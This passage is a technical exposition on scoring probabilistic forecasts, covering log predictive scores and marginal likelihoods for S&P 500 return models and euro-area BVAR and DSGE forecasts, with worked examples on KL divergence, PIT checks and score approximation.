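GARCH, which lets the variance change from day to day, scores 996 nats higher than the Gaussian model. Fatter tails account for most of a further gain of 257 nats. EGARCH, which treats rises and falls differently, scores only 25 nats higher than GARCH. Bao and colleagues also used daily S&P 500 returns, along with NASDAQ returns, and combined ten distributions with eight volatility equations. They found strong evidence against GARCH with normal shocks and in favour of models that allow for skewed returns and for asymmetry and long memory in the variance.

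### From a tiny daily edge to overwhelming odds

t-GARCH leads the mixture by 0.0026 nats per day, about what a normal forecast loses if its standard deviation is wrong by 5 per cent. This is too small to notice on a typical day, but the daily density ratios multiply, and a ratio of 1.0026 per day compounds to about 200 million over 7,324 days. If the edge were the same every day, t-GARCH would reach odds of 20 to 1 over the mixture after about 1,150 trading days, and over the Gaussian model after about 18.

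The mixture's advantage over the Gaussian model is very uneven across days. On 19 October 1987 the index fell by 20.5 per cent, a log return of −22.9. Geweke and Amisano (2007), in *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns*, calculate that this is 22 standard deviations below the mean daily return of the twentieth century. A normal forecast with that mean and standard deviation would have scored about −246 that day, almost a fifth of the Gaussian model's total shortfall. The mixture scored much better because a 5 per cent fall on the previous trading day had widened its central 90 per cent range from 3.6 to 12.5 percentage points. It gave a probability of just under 2 per cent to a loss at least as large as the one that followed.

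Odds of 200 million to one also don't measure sampling error. If the daily difference between two models' log scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and no autocorrelation, the sum over 7,324 days has a standard deviation of about 17 nats. One of two equally good models could then easily lead by 19 nats by chance.

### When the sum is a log marginal likelihood

A short derivation shows why a Bayesian model's log scores, summed from the first observation, equal its log marginal likelihood. Let m_t be the marginal likelihood of the first t observations:

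m_t = ∫ p(θ) p(y₁, …, y_t | θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters and p(θ) for their prior density. The predictive density for day t averages over the posterior from the previous t − 1 days:

p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = ∫ p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, θ) p(θ | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) dθ

By Bayes' rule, that posterior is p(θ) p(y₁, …, y_{t−1} | θ) / m_{t−1}. Substituting it into the integral gives m_t / m_{t−1}. Multiplying these ratios from the first day to the last cancels everything except m_T, since m₀ is one:

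(m₁ / 1) × (m₂ / m₁) × … × (m_T / m_{T−1}) = m_T

The sum of the log scores is therefore ln m_T, and the difference between two models' sums is their log Bayes factor. If the models start with equal probabilities, a lead of 19 nats gives posterior odds of about 200 million to one. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that this factorisation has been used since at least 1984, when A. P. Dawid proposed prequential analysis, which judges a model by its successive forecasts.

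The identity breaks down in four common situations, though to different degrees.

Leaving the first R days out of the sum does the least harm. If the model is still fitted to those days, the remaining sum is ln m_T − ln m_R, which is the log marginal likelihood of the later data with the posterior after R days as the prior.

With a rolling window, the ratios no longer cancel. The numerator for day t covers the 1,251 days ending on day t, but the denominator for the next day covers only the last 1,250 of them, because the window has dropped the oldest day. The product is still a joint density for the whole sequence, but it comes from a forecasting procedure that keeps discarding old data, and no fixed prior over θ produces it.

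Plugged-in estimates involve neither a prior nor an average over θ, so their log scores do not sum to a log marginal likelihood. How much plugging in changes the score depends on the amount of data. In a 2013 study of three macroeconomic models, summarised on the ECB's *John Geweke* page of working-paper abstracts, averaging over the parameters instead of plugging in their most probable values raised the density of quarterly US outcomes by 50.4 per cent on average. With 1,250 daily returns and a handful of parameters, the two methods give nearly the same density, so the choice between them explains very little of the 257-nat difference between t-GARCH and GARCH.

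Finally, the forecasts must be one period ahead. A two-day-ahead forecast doesn't use the return from the day in between, so the product of p(y₃ | y₁) and p(y₄ | y₁, y₂) is not the model's joint density for y₃ and y₄.

### A different winner with longer samples

The scores in *Optimal Prediction Pools* omit the early data and come from rolling windows, so Geweke and Amisano do not call them log marginal likelihoods. They still conclude from the 19-nat difference that a formal Bayesian comparison would give overwhelming odds in favour of t-GARCH, but the results in their 2007 paper make this doubtful.

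That paper scores nearly the same models on the same index in two ways. t-GARCH is slightly ahead of the best mixture when the models are fitted to rolling windows of 1,250 days. With growing samples, which keep all earlier data, the best mixtures beat every other type of model by more than 200 nats. Growing samples are closer to the formal comparison because their ratios do cancel.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the number of parameters. A mixture with five states and five components in each has 25 means, 25 variances and 40 free probabilities, or 90 parameters, while t-GARCH has about five. Suppose estimating each parameter lowers the log score by 1/(2R) nats per forecast, where R is the number of observations used. Over 7,324 forecasts, the loss per parameter is then 2.9 nats with a rolling window of 1,250 days, but about 1.0 with a sample that grows from 1,250 to 8,574 days.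 For 90 parameters the difference is about 180 nats, close to the 200 or so that Geweke and Amisano report for mixtures that allow autocorrelated returns. This calculation is rough because the prior also restrains the estimates.

By the same arithmetic, t-GARCH should have gained about ten nats from the longer samples, but its score did not improve. Geweke and Amisano treat such comparisons as evidence on whether a model's best parameter values are stable, since more history should help if they are, but old data can worsen its forecasts if they drift.

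The ranking also varies by market. For the dollar-pound exchange rate, the best mixture leads t-GARCH by more than 300 nats with rolling windows and more than 500 with growing samples. For one-year and ten-year bonds, the two models score almost the same.

The growing-sample sums still exclude the first 1,250 days. A full marginal likelihood would include those days, when a model with 90 parameters would forecast largely from its prior. The mixture's lead of 200 nats might therefore shrink or disappear, depending on the prior.

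### The prior and the first few forecasts

A small example makes the role of the prior visible. Outcomes come from N(μ, 1), and the prior for μ is N(0, τ²). Before any data arrive, the predictive density is N(0, 1 + τ²), so the first log score is

−½ ln(2π(1 + τ²)) − y₁² / (2(1 + τ²))

Once τ is large, each tenfold increase lowers this score by about ln 10, or 2.30 nats, without limit. The later forecasts hardly change, because a few observations outweigh the prior. If the true μ is zero, raising τ from 1 to 100 lowers the expected sum over 100 observations by 4.6 nats, of which 4.0 come from the first forecast and 4.3 from the first three, even though the two posteriors after 100 observations are almost identical.

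A prior meant to be uninformative can thus make the Bayes factor favour whichever model has fewer parameters. As the prior becomes infinitely wide, the marginal likelihood goes to zero however well the model fits, a result known as Bartlett's paradox. Geweke and Amisano give this as a reason to score only the forecasts after the first 1,250 days.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, reach a similar recommendation for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Leave-p-out cross-validation does this for every possible test set of p observations and takes the mean log score. Fong and Holmes prove that the log marginal likelihood of n observations is the sum of these means from p = 1 to p = n.

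The proof uses the exchangeability of the data: their joint density is the same in every order, so one can average the sum of log scores over all n! orders. In this average, the term in position i is the mean log score of one observation after training on i − 1 others, taken over all choices of the observation and the training set. This is the leave-p-out score with p = n − i + 1, and summing over the positions gives the result. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, expresses the same quantity as an average of leave-one-out scores over all subsets of the data.

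Seen this way, the marginal likelihood includes many forecasts made from very little data. The term with p = n has no training data, and a tenth of the terms use less than 5 per cent of the observations on average for training. Fong and Holmes suggest starting the sum only after a preparatory phase, for example once the model has trained on 10 per cent of the data. They test this on 100 observations from a straight line with known noise, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. The prior variance in the table applies to the coefficients other than the intercept.

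| Score | Prior variance | Constant | Line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| Log marginal likelihood | 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| After training on at least 10 observations | 1 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| After training on at least 10 observations | 10,000 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood prefers the constant to the true model by 2 nats. After the preparatory phase, the line wins under both priors by almost the same margin. (Fong and Holmes rescale the sums in the last two rows to 100 observations.)

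A longer preparatory phase makes the prior matter even less, but it also weakens the penalty on unnecessary parameters. Requiring at least 90 training observations reduces the line's lead over the quadratic under the wide prior from 1.39 nats to 0.18. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, and Fong and Holmes cite Jun Shao's 1993 result that it can fail to find the right linear model even with unlimited data. How much training data to require depends on the purpose. A forecaster who already has 1,250 days of returns has little use for a score that depends on how well the model would have predicted from ten days.

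Daily returns are not exchangeable, because volatility depends on the recent past. The sum of log scores, taken in time order, still equals the log marginal likelihood, but the link to cross-validation does not hold.

### Pools of the six models

The best pool weights for the whole sample are 0.417 for t-GARCH, 0.319 for EGARCH, 0.264 for the mixture, and zero for the other three models. With these weights, the pool scores −9,264.83, 53 nats higher than t-GARCH alone. Stochastic volatility gets zero weight, although on its own it scores 88 nats higher than EGARCH.

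The best pool of two models combines EGARCH and the mixture, with slightly more weight on the mixture. It excludes t-GARCH, the best single model, but beats it by 37 nats. A pool gains from models whose errors differ, so Geweke and Amisano also measure what each model contributes to a pool by removing it and choosing new weights for the rest.

| Model removed | Weight in the full pool | Loss in nats |
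|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.264 | 31.25 |
| EGARCH | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| t-GARCH | 0.417 | 15.51 |

The order of the losses is the reverse of the order of the weights. The other two models can largely replace t-GARCH, but nothing else in the set can replace the mixture. EGARCH probably helps because it treats rises and falls differently. In the 2007 paper, simulated returns from the mixture showed much less of this asymmetry than actual S&P 500 returns in three of seven five-year periods.

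A forecaster in 1980 could not have known the best weights for 2005. When Geweke and Amisano chose each day's weights from past scores alone, the pool scored only 3 nats less than it did with the best weights. It still led t-GARCH by about 50 nats. If the t-GARCH densities had been the true ones, the probability of a lead that large would have been below one in 10²¹. Equal weights on the three useful models scored −9,265.62, less than one nat below the best pool, although picking those three required hindsight.

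*Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False* (Durham and Geweke, 2014) extended the comparison to 42 models of the same index from 1990 to March 2010. Six used past daily returns, 18 used price movements over five-minute intervals, and 18 used the VIX, a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices. Among the simplest versions, the daily model scored best and the five-minute model worst. With more flexible distributions and volatility patterns, the best five-minute model came first, ahead of the best daily model and the best VIX model. The initial ranking therefore depended more on how each model used its data than on the value of the data.

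By the end of the sample, the best pool gave the daily and five-minute groups weights of about 0.40 each and the options group the rest. It assigned the outcomes a density up to 5.29 per cent higher than conventional models did, or about 0.05 nats per day. A procedure modelled on Bayesian averaging put almost all its weight on one group on most days, switched abruptly between groups, and scored worse than some simple combinations.

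### Checking one model against the data

The sums rank the six models but do not show how any of them fails. Researchers examine that with the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a model gave a 30 per cent probability to a return of −0.4 or lower, and the return was −0.4, the PIT value is 0.30.

If the forecast distributions are correct, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, because an outcome has, for example, a 30 per cent chance of falling below the forecast's 30 per cent point. For forecasts one period ahead, this is true whatever happened before, so the values are also independent of one another. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. If high values tend to follow high values, the model has missed a pattern over time.

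Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, apply both methods to five models of S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005 and find that each method reveals strengths and weaknesses that the other does not. For example, in their 2007 paper they split the mixture's forecast distribution for each day into ten equally probable parts and counted how often the return fell into each. Nearly all the shares were between 9 and 11 per cent, so the widths and tails of the forecasts were about right on average. But the PIT values were clearly autocorrelated, which the model's high score did not reveal. Forecasts of the total return over ten days were less accurate, with too few outcomes in the tails.

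The two methods also led to different conclusions about how much history to use. Growing samples gave the mixture a much higher log predictive score, but rolling windows gave PIT values closer to uniform, which Geweke and Amisano found somewhat surprising. Both results can hold because forecasts can have uniform PIT values and still omit useful information. In the earlier example of a switching mean, a forecaster who ignores the previous outcome and always uses an equal mixture of N(1,1) and N(−1,1) has exactly uniform PIT values. These forecasts still score 0.337 nats below the true conditional distribution on average, and this shortfall shows up in the PIT values only as autocorrelation.

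Bao and colleagues use the PIT to check a single model and the log score to compare several, and show how the two are related. They convert each PIT value into z, the point on a standard normal distribution with the same probability below it. If the model is right, the z values are independent draws from N(0,1). Converting y to z leaves the ratio of the true density to the forecast density unchanged, as any smooth one-to-one change of variable would. The KL divergence from the truth to the forecast therefore equals the divergence from the actual distribution of z, given the past, to N(0,1).

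This lets a researcher estimate a model's shortfall from the truth without a competing model. Suppose the z values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but each has a correlation of ρ with the one before. The shortfall is then −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats per forecast. A correlation of 0.1 gives a shortfall of 0.005 nats per day, or 37 nats over 7,324 days, almost twice the gap between t-GARCH and the mixture. The estimate can include only the patterns that the researcher looks for in z, and it leaves out what a forecaster could gain from other information, such as the five-minute prices that Durham and Geweke used.

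## Euro-area forecasts for three, seven and fifteen variables

The S&P 500 comparison scored a single series, but a central bank needs forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates together. A model's joint score depends on which series the researcher includes. Berg (2015), in *Multivariate Forecasting with BVARs and DSGE Models*, compared 11 models of the euro area on three sets of variables, and some models ranked differently from one set to the next.

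A vector autoregression (VAR) regresses each of several series on the recent values of all of them. Berg used the previous two quarters, so a VAR has 21 coefficients with three variables, 105 with seven and 465 with fifteen. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) has the same equations and adds a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. A DSGE model also links every series to the others, but derives the links from economic theory using far fewer parameters. The labels below give the number of variables in each model, so BVAR-23 is a Bayesian VAR fitted to 23 series.

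The three-variable set contains GDP, the GDP deflator (a broad price index) and a short-term interest rate. The seven-variable set adds consumption, investment, employment and real wages. The fifteen-variable set adds trade, the exchange rate, two more price indices, and output, prices and an interest rate for the rest of the world. The two largest BVARs also use series such as oil prices, share prices and consumer confidence.

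Berg first fitted each model to data from 1984 to 1998 and forecast the four quarters of 1999. Berg then added one quarter of data at a time, refitting the models and forecasting again, for 49 rounds in all. Every model used the same revised figures, published by 2012, which no forecaster had at the time.

All models in a given column of the table forecast the same variables one quarter ahead. For BVAR-38, for example, the first column uses only the joint density of GDP, the deflator and the interest rate.

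| Model | Three variables | Seven variables | Fifteen variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-3 | −216.1 | | |
| VAR-7 | −220.8 | −524.0 | |
| VAR-15 | −254.6 | −609.1 | −1,595.4 |
| BVAR-3 | −209.8 | | |
| BVAR-7 | −208.9 | −485.3 | |
| BVAR-15 | −207.1 | −484.0 | −1,194.2 |
| BVAR-23 | −202.3 | −485.3 | −1,246.8 |
| BVAR-38 | −212.1 | −515.3 | −1,302.2 |
| DSGE-3 | −205.4 | | |
| DSGE-7 | −209.0 | −484.0 | |
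| DSGE-15 | −185.4 | −409.2 | −1,129.6 |

DSGE-15 has the highest score in every column. DSGE-7 comes sixth on three variables, behind three of the BVARs, but on seven variables it ties with BVAR-15 for second place. Its forecasts are the same in both columns, and only the scored variables differ.

Most of these gaps are small. DSGE-7 trails BVAR-23 by 6.7 nats on three variables, or 0.14 nats per forecast. If the quarterly difference between two models' log scores had a standard deviation of one nat and no autocorrelation, the sum over 49 quarters would have a standard deviation of 7 nats, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The large unrestricted VAR is much more clearly worse. VAR-15 scores 38 nats below VAR-3 on three variables and 401 nats below BVAR-15 on fifteen. On the three-variable set, the prior prevents this deterioration in models with up to 23 variables, but BVAR-38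 does worse than BVAR-23 in every column. Berg suspects that uncertainty about BVAR-38's covariance matrix, which has 741 separate elements, caused this.

### How a joint score splits

A joint density splits across variables at a single date in the same way as it does over time:

ln p(y₁, y₂) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁)

The ratio of the true density to the forecast density splits likewise, so averaging its log over the true distribution also splits the KL divergence:

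KL for both = KL for y₁ + average KL for y₂ given y₁

Neither term on the right can be negative, so adding a variable never reduces a model's divergence from the truth. But it may increase one model's divergence much more than another's, and this can reverse their ranking.

Suppose two variables are jointly normal with means of zero, variances of one and a correlation of 0.8. Model A has the right variances but assumes no correlation. Model B has the right correlation but doubles both variances.

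| KL divergence in nats | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First variable alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second variable alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second variable given the first | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Both jointly | 0.51 | 0.19 |

A's forecast distribution for each variable alone matches the truth, but B's joint distribution is much closer to the truth because A ignores the correlation between the two variables. Over 49 forecasts, A would lead by an average of 4.7 nats on each variable, while B would lead by an average of 15.6 nats on the pair. A's joint divergence is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the true correlation, so B leads on the pair whenever ρ is above about 0.57.

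Model A is better for forecasting inflation alone. Model B is better for estimating the probability that growth and inflation are both below average, because it gives the correct figure of 40 per cent, while A gives 25.

Including a false correlation lowers the expected log score more than omitting a real one of the same size. If two variables were uncorrelated, a forecast with the right variances but a correlation of 0.8 would lose 1.27 nats on average, compared with 0.51 for A, which omits a real correlation of 0.8. The number of correlations also grows quickly, from 3 with three variables to 21 with seven and 105 with fifteen.

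Berg's scores can be split the same way. Berg treats every predictive density as normal, so subtracting a model's score on three variables from its score on seven gives exactly its score for the four added variables given the first three.

| Model | First three variables | Next four, given the first three | Last eight, given the first seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR-15 | −207.1 | −276.9 | −710.2 |
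| BVAR-23 | −202.3 | −283.0 | −761.5 |
| DSGE-7 | −209.0 | −275.0 | |
| DSGE-15 | −185.4 | −223.8 | −720.4 |

DSGE-7 trails BVAR-23 by 6.7 nats on the first three variables but gains 8.0 nats from consumption, investment, employment and wages, so its total over the seven variables is higher. DSGE-15 also has a higher total than BVAR-15 on all fifteen variables, but its advantage comes entirely from the first seven. Given those seven, BVAR-15 forecasts the remaining eight better by 10 nats.

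### Whether the DSGE models get the links right

The DSGE models' log scores are higher than their point forecasts would suggest. DSGE-3 has the largest squared errors of all 11 models on the three-variable set one quarter ahead, but the third-highest log score. Berg suspects that economic theory gives these models a plausible pattern of covariances.

The joint scores alone cannot confirm this, because a model can also score higher if its forecast distribution for each individual variable has the right width. Subtracting the single-variable scores from the joint score would help to separate the two sources of gain, but Berg reports only joint scores. In the example above, this difference is 0.51 nats per forecast for the truth and for model B, and zero for model A.

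Berg's test of event probabilities is less favourable to the theory-based models. In 44.9 per cent of the quarters, GDP growth was above 1.5 per cent a year and inflation was below 2 per cent. One quarter ahead, DSGE-7 and DSGE-15 gave this combination an average probability of about 26 per cent. The mean squared gap between DSGE-15's probability and the result (1 if the combination occurred, 0 if not) was 0.267. A constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.250, and BVAR-23 scored 0.216. DSGE-15 nevertheless had the highest log score for the three-variable set, which includes growth and inflation. Berg thinks DSGE-15's assumption of a common growth trend for all real variables may be too restrictive. The event test cannot isolate the link between growth and inflation, since an error in either forecast alone would distort the probability.

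Herbst and Schorfheide (2012), in *Evaluating DSGE Model Forecasts of Comovements*, test the links between variables more directly, using US data. They ask how a model's growth forecast changes when future inflation is given, and whether the revised forecast is more accurate. In their small DSGE model, the correlation between output and inflation is about −0.5. If the variables are jointly normal and the correlation is right, knowing inflation should reduce the typical error in the output forecast by about 13 per cent, but the error increased.

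A larger model of the same type as DSGE-7 had almost no correlation between output and inflation, which was consistent with the data. But its correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between inflation and interest rates failed the same kind of test, while the small model's correlation of nearly zero passed. The larger model was therefore better on one pair of variables and worse on the other, which a single joint score would not show.

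### The highest score with the largest errors

For forecasts of fifteen variables four quarters ahead, the models' ranking by log score is almost the reverse of their ranking by squared error. For the squared-error ranking, Berg divides each variable's mean squared error by the variable's variance over the evaluation period and adds up the results, so that no variable dominates because of its units.

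| Model | Summed squared error | Log predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| BVAR-23 | 17.78 | −1,250.5 |
| BVAR-38 | 17.83 | −1,235.2 |
| BVAR-15 | 21.64 | −1,252.4 |
| DSGE-15 | 23.00 | −1,185.4 |
| VAR-15 | 28.90 | −1,181.7 |

VAR-15 has the highest log score and the largest errors. None of the point forecasts is very good. Always forecasting each variable's average over the period, which no forecaster could have known in advance, would have given a summed squared error of about 15.

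The formula for a normal forecast explains how a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If m variables have a forecast covariance matrix S, and e is the vector of forecast errors, the log score is

−½ [ m ln 2π + ln |S| + e′S⁻¹e ]

As with a single variable, a wider forecast lowers the score through ln |S| but reduces the last term's penalty for forecast errors. Summed squared error does not depend on S.

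VAR-15 estimates 465 coefficients from between 60 and 108 quarters of data. Its simulated forecasts allow for uncertainty about those coefficients, so their distributions are likely to be very wide a year ahead, which would reduce the log-score penalty for its large errors. The BVARs have smaller errors, but their forecast distributions may have been too narrow. Berg does not report the widths, so this explanation is only probable. One quarter ahead, VAR-15 has the lowest log score and the largest errors. Rankings can change with the horizon because the models' errors and the widths of their forecast distributions grow at different rates.

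The log score also depends on whether errors in different variables match the correlations in the forecast. Suppose a forecast of two variables has variances of one and a correlation of 0.8. If both outcomes are one unit above their forecasts, the summed squared error is 2. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, the sum is still 2, but the log score is 4.44 nats lower because the positive correlation makes errors of opposite sign very unlikely.

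VAR-15 leads DSGE-15 by only 3.7 nats. It is 59 nats behind on the first seven variables but 63 ahead on the remaining eight given those seven. If the evaluation stops at the end of 2007, DSGE-15 has the higher score (−698.1 against −707.1) but also the largest summed squared error of the five models (28.81). The two measures therefore still conflict, but for DSGE-15 instead of VAR-15.

### What a single number can hide

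Berg's other measure of point accuracy is the log determinant of the matrix of mean squared errors, which also reflects how errors in different variables move together. Lower values are better. For the shorter period, DSGE-15 is the worst of the five models by summed squared error four quarters ahead, but the second best by the log determinant.

Adolfson, Lindé and Villani (2007), in *Forecasting Performance of an Open Economy DSGE Model*, had already questioned whether the log determinant and Bayesian model probabilities are good measures of overall forecasting performance. They compared an open-economy DSGE model with VARs and simpler benchmarks on euro-area data from 1994 to 2002. In addition to such summary measures, they assessed point forecasts, forecast intervals and full distributions, for variables singly and jointly. The DSGE model compared well with the statistical models.

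The log determinant can mislead. In a hypothetical example, model C's errors in two variables each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Model D's errors each have a variance of 0.5 and are uncorrelated. D's mean squared error is half of C's for both variables, but C has the lower determinant, 0.19 against 0.25, because it forecasts the difference between the two variables much better. The error in that difference has a variance of 0.2 for C and 1 for D.

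The joint log score has the same property. If both models forecast normal distributions with the correct error covariances, C scores an average of 0.14 nats higher than D on the pair, although D scores 0.35 nats higher on each variable alone. This ranking is appropriate for someone who trades on the gap between two interest rates, but wrong for someone who needs to know the level of each.

### Scoring only the variables of interest

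*Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models* (Andersson and Karlsson, 2007) proposes scoring only the variables that the forecaster wants to predict. A forecaster may add other series to a VAR because their past values could help predict GDP. The model's marginal likelihood also depends on how well the model predicts these added series, so adding one can change it even if the GDP forecast stays the same.

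Ding and Karlsson (2012) add in *Model averaging and variable selection in VAR models* that joint likelihoods are not comparable when the models cover different sets of variables. Even a change of units could then reverse the ranking, because it shifts the scores of only the models that include the rescaled series.

The remedy is to integrate the other variables out of the predictive density before scoring it. For a normal density, this just means deleting their entries from the mean vector and the covariance matrix. Past values of the other variables still contribute to the forecast. For example, a VAR of GDP and share prices forecasts next quarter's GDP from the history of both, but the researcher scores only the density for GDP.

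Ding and Karlsson point out that multiplying these one-step densities over the whole sample does not give the density of the GDP series alone, because each forecast also uses the observed share prices. The sum of log scores for a subset is therefore not a log marginal likelihood for that subset in the usual sense, even for a Bayesian model scored from the first observation, though it still measures how well the model forecast GDP.

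Andersson and Karlsson tested their proposal on 100 simulated data sets. The variable of interest depended on its own past and on that of one other variable, and the candidates also included five series that did not help predict it. They fitted the 42 possible models with up to four variables, and weighted each by its prior probability times its predictive likelihood for the variable of interest. When they scored one-step forecasts on 70 held-out observations, the models containing the useful variable had a total weight of 0.92, while those containing any given useless variable had at most 0.15. With eight-step forecasts these figures were 0.28 and 0.20, so the scores hardly distinguished the useful variable from the others. Andersson and Karlsson attribute this to forecast distributions widening rapidly as the horizon grows.

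Ding and Karlsson suggest starting the one-step scores at the first observation instead of reserving some data for training. This uses the whole sample and may distinguish more sharply between models, but it also includes the early forecasts, which depend mainly on the prior.

A subset score does not measure errors in the variables it leaves out. A model could lead on GDP and still give poor joint forecasts of GDP and employment. The forecaster should choose the subset before looking at the scores, because the choice can favour a particular model. DSGE-7, for example, moved from sixth place to joint second when the set of scored variables changed.

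### Computing the score from simulated forecasts

The predictive density at the outcome often has no formula. Karlsson (2012), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, shows that the one-step density of a VAR with a standard uninformative prior is a multivariate Student t. Two or more steps ahead, the forecast depends on products of uncertain coefficients, so the predictive density has no closed form. For a DSGE model, even the posterior distribution of the parameters has no formula.

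Researchers therefore simulate possible futures. For each one, they draw a set of parameters from the posterior, draw random shocks for the coming quarters, and calculate the outcome with the model's equations. Berg keeps 5,000 such futures for each forecast. Turning these 5,000 points into a density is difficult, especially when each point has fifteen coordinates.

Berg follows Adolfson and colleagues in using a normal approximation. Berg takes a normal density with the mean and covariance of the simulated futures and evaluates it at the actual outcome. With fifteen variables, this requires estimating 15 means and 120 variances and covariances. Estimating these 135 numbers from 5,000 independent draws lowers the expected log score by only about 0.014 nats per forecast, using the rule that each estimated parameter lowers it by one over twice the number of observations.

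The assumption of normality can cause a larger error, which extra draws do not reduce. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* that the approximation uses only the mean and variance of a forecast. Two models with the same mean and variance get the same score even if one has much fatter tails. For the daily stock returns, the approximation would probably have removed much of the advantage of t-GARCH over GARCH.

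A *kernel estimate* places a small bump of density on each simulated future and averages the bumps, without assuming a shape for the distribution. With a few variables, enough simulated futures fall near the outcome for the average to be informative, but with fifteen hardly any do, so Berg rules the method out. Wider bumps would cover the gaps but also spread out the forecast. Krüger and colleagues found that, even for a single variable, log scores from kernel estimates varied greatly between simulations.

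For many models, a better method is to average *conditional densities*. Given the coefficients and the error covariance, a VAR with normal shocks has a normal forecast density at every horizon, and its mean and covariance can be calculated exactly. Andersson and Karlsson evaluate this density at the observed outcome for each posterior draw of the parameters and average the results. They simulate only the parameters, because the density already accounts for the future shocks. In the one-variable simulation by Krüger and colleagues, this method was more accurate with 50 parameter draws than a kernel estimate with 20,000 simulated outcomes.

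This average needs more draws as the number of variables grows. A draw that predicts every variable slightly better than other draws gives the outcome a much higher joint density, so a few draws can dominate the average. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) used 500 draws. The table shows an example of how each method's error grows, and its kernel row uses independent standard normal variables.

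| Error | Three variables | Seven variables | Fifteen variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation: nats lost per forecast when the true density is a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Kernel estimate: expected number of 5,000 draws within half a standard deviation of the centre on every variable | 281 | 6 | 0.003 |
| Average of conditional densities: relative standard error with 500 draws | 6% | 12% | 45% |

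The last row assumes that the variables are independent, that uncertainty about their means accounts for a third of the forecast variance, and that every outcome is one forecast standard deviation from its mean. With fifteen variables, a 45 per cent error in the density lowers the log score by roughly 0.1 nats on average, or about 5 nats over 49 forecasts, because the log of a noisy average tends to be below the log of the true value. With 5,000 draws, the error falls to 14 per cent and the average loss over the 49 forecasts falls to about 0.5 nats.

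Some variables in a DSGE model, such as productivity, are not in the data, so the model also needs the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that tracks these hidden variables. Each quarter, the filter forecasts the observed series, then uses the forecast error to correct its estimate of the hidden variables. For a linear model with normal shocks and fixed parameters, it gives the exact mean and covariance of the forecast.

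Warne, Coenen and Christoffel (2013), in *Predictive likelihood comparisons with DSGE and DSGE-VAR models*, use a version of the filter that allows for missing observations, so it can score any subset of the variables. To score GDP and inflation four quarters ahead, a researcher marks all series as missing for the next three quarters and all but those two as missing in the fourth. The likelihood of the remaining observations, averaged over posterior draws of the parameters, gives the predictive likelihood. For linear models with normal shocks, the filter itself adds no error, so the only error comes from averaging over a limited number of draws.

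Berg notes that a later version of that work, *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*, found only small differences between this method and the normal approximation. DSGE-15's 65-nat lead over BVAR-15 on fifteen variables is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the approximation. VAR-15's 3.7-nat lead four quarters ahead is less secure. In the Student t example, assuming normality loses 11 nats over 49 forecasts. Much of this loss would cancel if both models had similar tails, but a modest difference between their tails would be enough to change their order.

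## Macroeconomic forecasts from one quarter to two years ahead

In Berg's comparison of fifteen-variable forecasts, VAR-15 had the lowest log score one quarter ahead and the highest four quarters ahead. An example with a single variable makes it possible to calculate how the horizon alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose y is the gap between inflation and its long-run average, and that it follows

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + e(t)

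where the shocks e(t) are independent draws from N(0,1). Nine-tenths of any gap carries over to the next quarter, so on average 66 per cent of it remains after one year and 43 per cent after two.

Model A is a random walk. Its forecast is centered on the current gap, with a variance that grows by 1 for each quarter ahead. Model B doesn't use the current gap and always forecasts the long-run distribution, whose variance is σ² = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

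| Forecast of y(t+h), made at t | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.9ʰ y(t) | V_h = (1 − 0.81ʰ) / 0.19 |
| Model A | y(t) | h |
| Model B | 0 | 5.26 |

The KL divergence from a true distribution N(μ, V) to a forecast N(m, v) is ½ [ ln(v/V) + (V + (μ − m)²)/v − 1 ]. The squared difference in means depends on y(t), whose average square is σ². Averaging over y(t) gives

KL for A = ½ [ ln(h / V_h) + 2σ²(1 − 0.9ʰ) / h − 1 ]

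KL for B = ½ ln(σ² / V_h) = −½ ln(1 − 0.81ʰ)

| Quarters ahead | True forecast variance | KL for A, in nats | KL for B, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 4.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 4.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

A is the better model up to six quarters ahead, and B from seven quarters on. A's central forecast is that the whole gap will remain, and B's is that none of it will. A's is therefore closer as long as more than half of the gap remains, and the remaining share falls from 53 per cent after six quarters to 48 per cent after seven. A's stated variance is also too large at long horizons. Eight quarters ahead it is 8, compared with a mean squared error of 6.0, but correcting it would improve A's log predictive likelihood by only 0.02 nats.

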